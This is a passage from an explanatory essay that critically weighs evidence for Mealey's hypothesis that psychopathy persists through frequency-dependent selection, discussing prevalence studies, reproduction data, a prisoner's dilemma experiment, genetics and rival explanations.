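Sanz-García and colleagues found no significant difference between samples from North America, mainland Europe, and Britain and Australia. That agrees with Mealey's prediction, but the test was weak. Even for the standard checklist alone, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0 to 3.7 per cent, so the analysis could easily have missed a threefold difference between societies. All the samples also came from Western countries.

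Differences within societies were easier to see. The estimated rate was 1.9 per cent in community samples, 8.1 per cent among university students and 12.9 per cent among people working in certain companies and professions, though the last figure comes from only three samples totalling 668 people. Among prisoners, rates and average scores tend to be higher in North America than in Europe, but this could reflect whom each country imprisons.

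Small-scale societies would provide a better test, since people lived by hunting and gathering for most of human evolution. Ene and colleagues found no studies that measured psychopathy in such societies. They expect psychopathic traits to be a disadvantage among hunter-gatherers, who depend on sharing food and childcare and ostracise people who don't cooperate.

Mealey found one apparent counterexample in a psychology textbook, which described antisocial personality disorder as rare or unknown among the Inuit, the Hutterites (a communal religious group) and Israelis raised on kibbutzim. She replied that secondary sociopaths don't develop in such close-knit communities, and that primary sociopaths leave them.

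This could be true, but it makes the prediction very hard to refute. If a community has few sociopaths, the primary ones may have left, and if it has many, the extra ones may be secondary. To test the reply, researchers would have to follow everyone born in a community, including those who later leave.

It is also unclear why frequency-dependent selection should produce the same share everywhere. In both Chicken and Frank's model, the equilibrium depends on the payoffs, which presumably differ between a kibbutz and a large city. One possible explanation draws on Mealey's point about slow genetic change: the current share may reflect average conditions over many past generations. But then psychopaths need not be doing as well as other people today, which weakens the next prediction.

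### Do psychopaths have fewer children?

At a stable equilibrium, cheaters leave as many descendants on average as cooperators. Many studies link psychopathic traits to earlier sex, more partners and less care for children, all of which might affect reproduction. But these findings don't show whether people with psychopathic traits leave as many descendants as other people, because having more partners need not mean having more surviving children.

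Ene and colleagues review studies with conflicting results on whether people with more psychopathic traits have more children. People with higher psychopathy scores had fewer children in one community sample but more in another, whose members were past reproductive age. In a third, manipulative and deceitful people had more children but fewer grandchildren. Among male convicts, these traits were also associated with more children, but impulsiveness and irresponsibility were associated with fewer.

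*Adaptiveness of dark personalities* (2025) found that people with higher psychopathy scores had more children after adjusting for age, sex, education, socioeconomic status and the size of the place they lived in. People with higher sadism scores had fewer. According to the paper, most earlier findings on psychopathy agree with its own, but some studies found no relationship.

A positive relationship is good evidence against a large reproductive penalty, but a population at equilibrium wouldn't show one. If psychopathy passed intact from parent to child and gave a 10 per cent advantage in surviving children, its share of the population would rise from 2 to 5 per cent in ten generations. For that share to level off, the advantage would have to disappear as psychopaths became more common, and these studies don't show whether it does.

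Most of the studies also measure traits across the general population, so they provide little evidence about the extreme 1 or 2 per cent. Suppose people average two children, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Researchers would need about 440 psychopaths to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that psychopaths have 10 per cent fewer children. At a prevalence of 1.2 per cent, they would have to screen nearly 37,000 people to find that many.

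Poor health is a more consistent disadvantage. Psychopathic traits, especially impulsive and antisocial ones, are associated with injuries, smoking, chronic disease and a lower estimated life expectancy. Some of this harm may come too late in life to reduce the number of children a person has. A possible benefit is that psychopathic people may spare their relatives. In the case files of 289 violent men, those with higher psychopathy scores had victims less closely related to them.

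### Sixty students play for money

The theory's most important prediction, that cheaters do better when they are rare, has the least evidence. None of the 27 studies in Ene and colleagues' table measures how psychopaths' reproductive success changes with their share of the population. Laboratory games can at least show how people with psychopathic traits fare against different partners.

Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026), in *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, gave 448 male students a 26-item psychopathy questionnaire. They recruited 31 students from the top quarter of scores and 29 from the bottom quarter. Each student played 40 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0, so taking turns exploiting each other paid as much as steady cooperation. Students earned one cent per point, plus a fixed five dollars.

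The high scorers were no more likely to defect overall, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. They did retaliate more:

| | Low scorers | High scorers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected in the first round or after the partner cooperated | 45% | 42% |
| Defected after the partner defected | 68% | 78% |
| Average total points | 74.0 | 73.5 |

After statistical adjustments, including for whether a player had just defected, high scorers earned about half a point more per round than low scorers, but lost about a point per round when they played each other. Low scorers also defected a lot against each other, and the odds of defection were about half as high in mixed pairs. The high scorers' better results in mixed pairs may therefore come more from cooperation than from exploitation, even though the pattern of earnings resembles the one expected of cheaters, who do badly against each other.

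Balbuena and colleagues then put the defection rates into a simulation with three types of player, in which types that earned more than average became more common. Low scorers made up most of the starting population and high scorers 5 per cent. Tit for tat won all 50 runs when it was the third type. The high scorers won all 50 when it was replaced by "prodigal" tit for tat, which defects 15 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates and forgives 15 per cent of defections.

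The program counted two types as extinct once their combined share fell below 2 per cent, so it could have missed a stable minority as small as the 1.2 per cent in the prevalence studies. However, the average payoffs show that no such minority was forming. If high scorers take the role of defectors in the coexistence rule, the payoffs over a whole game are:

| Other type | T | R | P | S | Outcome with only these two types |
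| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low scorers | 81 | 80 | 75 | 74 | High scorers take over |
| Tit for tat | 78 | 100 | 75 | 74 | The starting mixture decides |
| Prodigal tit for tat | 83 | 86 | 75 | 74 | The starting mixture decides |

A stable mixture needs S to be greater than P, but in the prisoner's dilemma S is always smaller. High scorers lead low scorers by one point whether they are rare or common. They can't invade an established population of prodigal players, because they would earn 83 points to the residents' 86. They won in the simulation only because they started among low scorers.

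The experiment is still a poor test of Mealey's hypothesis. The high scorers averaged 65.7 on a scale from 26 to 104, barely above its midpoint, so most were probably far from being psychopaths. They also had to stay with one partner for 40 rounds, whereas the sociopaths Mealey describes move on to new partners. She predicted that sociopaths would do better than average with randomly assigned, changing partners, and worse in repeated games with partners they had chosen, but the experiment tested neither situation.

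Balbuena and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 24 psychopathic patients, who defected more than other men against a computer playing tit for two tats. That program is easy to exploit, and TESTER exploited it in Axelrod's second tournament. The result therefore doesn't show how psychopaths would fare against people who retaliate at once.

Balbuena and colleagues suggest that psychopathy persists because everyone adjusts how selfishly they behave. They prefer to describe a generally cooperative population in which a minority of acts, rather than a minority of people, are psychopathic. Students with low psychopathy scores defected without provocation 45 per cent of the time, which fits the idea that everyone sometimes acts selfishly better than the idea that the population is generally cooperative.

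### What the genes suggest

Twin and family studies attribute 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in psychopathic traits to genetic differences. Mealey's hypothesis requires a substantial genetic contribution, but so do rival hypotheses. The heritability estimates don't explain why selection has left these differences in place.

Frequency-dependent selection is one form of balancing selection, which keeps several variants of a gene in a population. It can hold some variants at intermediate frequencies for a very long time, so geneticists would look for old, common variants that help in some circumstances and hurt in others. Under mutation-selection balance, they would instead expect many rare, mostly recent variants, each slightly harmful.

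The evidence does not yet identify either pattern. According to Ene and colleagues, researchers haven't firmly established what role balancing selection plays in human personality. Genes seem to make people more vulnerable to psychopathy rather than causing it directly. Many genes are involved, so harmful mutations can occur in many places. This makes mutation a plausible explanation, but it doesn't rule out balancing selection.

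The number of genes involved is a bigger problem for the idea of a fixed class of cheaters. Suppose genes account for half the variation in psychopathic traits, each adding a little, and psychopaths are the top 1 per cent. If a psychopath has a child with a randomly chosen partner, the child has only about a 4 per cent chance of reaching the same cut-off. In the replicator dynamics, offspring inherit their parent's strategy intact, whereas reproduction breaks up this combination of genes in every generation.

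Mealey herself described primary sociopaths as one extreme of a continuous trait influenced by many genes. Frequency-dependent selection could still make that extreme more or less common by shifting the trait's average or spread in the population. But such a shift would also change ordinary people's tendencies, and a model with two fixed types doesn't describe that.

### Rival explanations

One alternative theory is that psychopathy is a response to a harsh childhood. In this theory, frequent stress early in life can make the body's stress response less active, leaving a person less sensitive to danger and disapproval. Such a person takes more risks and puts more effort into finding mates than into raising children. This behavior could be an advantage where life is short and unpredictable, no matter how many others do the same, so the theory doesn't require frequency-dependent selection.

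Some findings fit the theory. For example, among male convicts, lack of empathy was associated with having more children, but only among those raised in families with substance abuse. Critics of this approach say it lacks the mathematical models that biologists use to study life histories, and that most of its evidence comes from educated Western populations.

This theory resembles Mealey's account of secondary sociopaths, but extends it to the callousness that she thought upbringing could hardly affect. In a study of 561 adoptive families, children whose biological mothers reported antisocial behaviour showed more callous traits at 27 months, despite having no contact with them. Adoptive mothers who gave more positive reinforcement reduced this inherited risk. Callousness in toddlers is not adult psychopathy, but the study suggests that the two pathways overlap.

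Others regard psychopathy as a disorder. They point to psychopaths' difficulty in recognising fear and pain in other people and to differences in brain regions that process emotion. On this view, psychopathy could persist through harmful mutations or as a side effect of traits that are useful in milder forms.

Defenders of the adaptive view reply that a brain can be different without being faulty. *The evolution of personality disorders* (2023) argues that exploiting others can be an effective, though risky, way to reproduce, and that some psychopaths seem well equipped for it. For example, they can judge from how people walk who would be an easy victim. But a trait can help people exploit others without being more useful when it is rare. Ene and colleagues add that little research has examined how often psychopaths' manipulation succeeds.

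### Tuning a model to 2 per cent

A low prevalence cannot decide between these explanations, because each can produce the same figure:

| Explanation | Assumptions | Resulting share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency-dependent selection | Snowdrift game with T = 51, R = 50, S = 49 and P = 0 | 2% |
| Harmful mutations | A mutation in any of 100 genes causes the trait, each gene mutates in one birth in 50,000, and carriers have 10% fewer surviving children | 2% |
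| Ordinary variation | A bell curve with the cut-off two standard deviations above average | 2.3% |

None of these assumptions comes from measurements, and each set was chosen to give a share of about 2 per cent. Choosing payoffs to match the prevalence shows only that the model can produce that number, although it would be informative if no choice of payoffs could.

A problem with Colman and Wilson's model is that it could match the other prevalence estimates just as easily. Raising the ratio of S − P to T − R from 49 to about 82 would give 1.2 per cent, and lowering it to about 21 would give 4.5 per cent.

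To test the theory, researchers would have to use the prevalence in one society to set the ratio and then predict something else. For example, they could measure how a change in policing affected the gains from cheating and calculate the new equilibrium before counting the cheaters. They would also have to show that cheaters pass the rarity test, a result that neither the harmful-mutation model nor the ordinary-variation model predicts.
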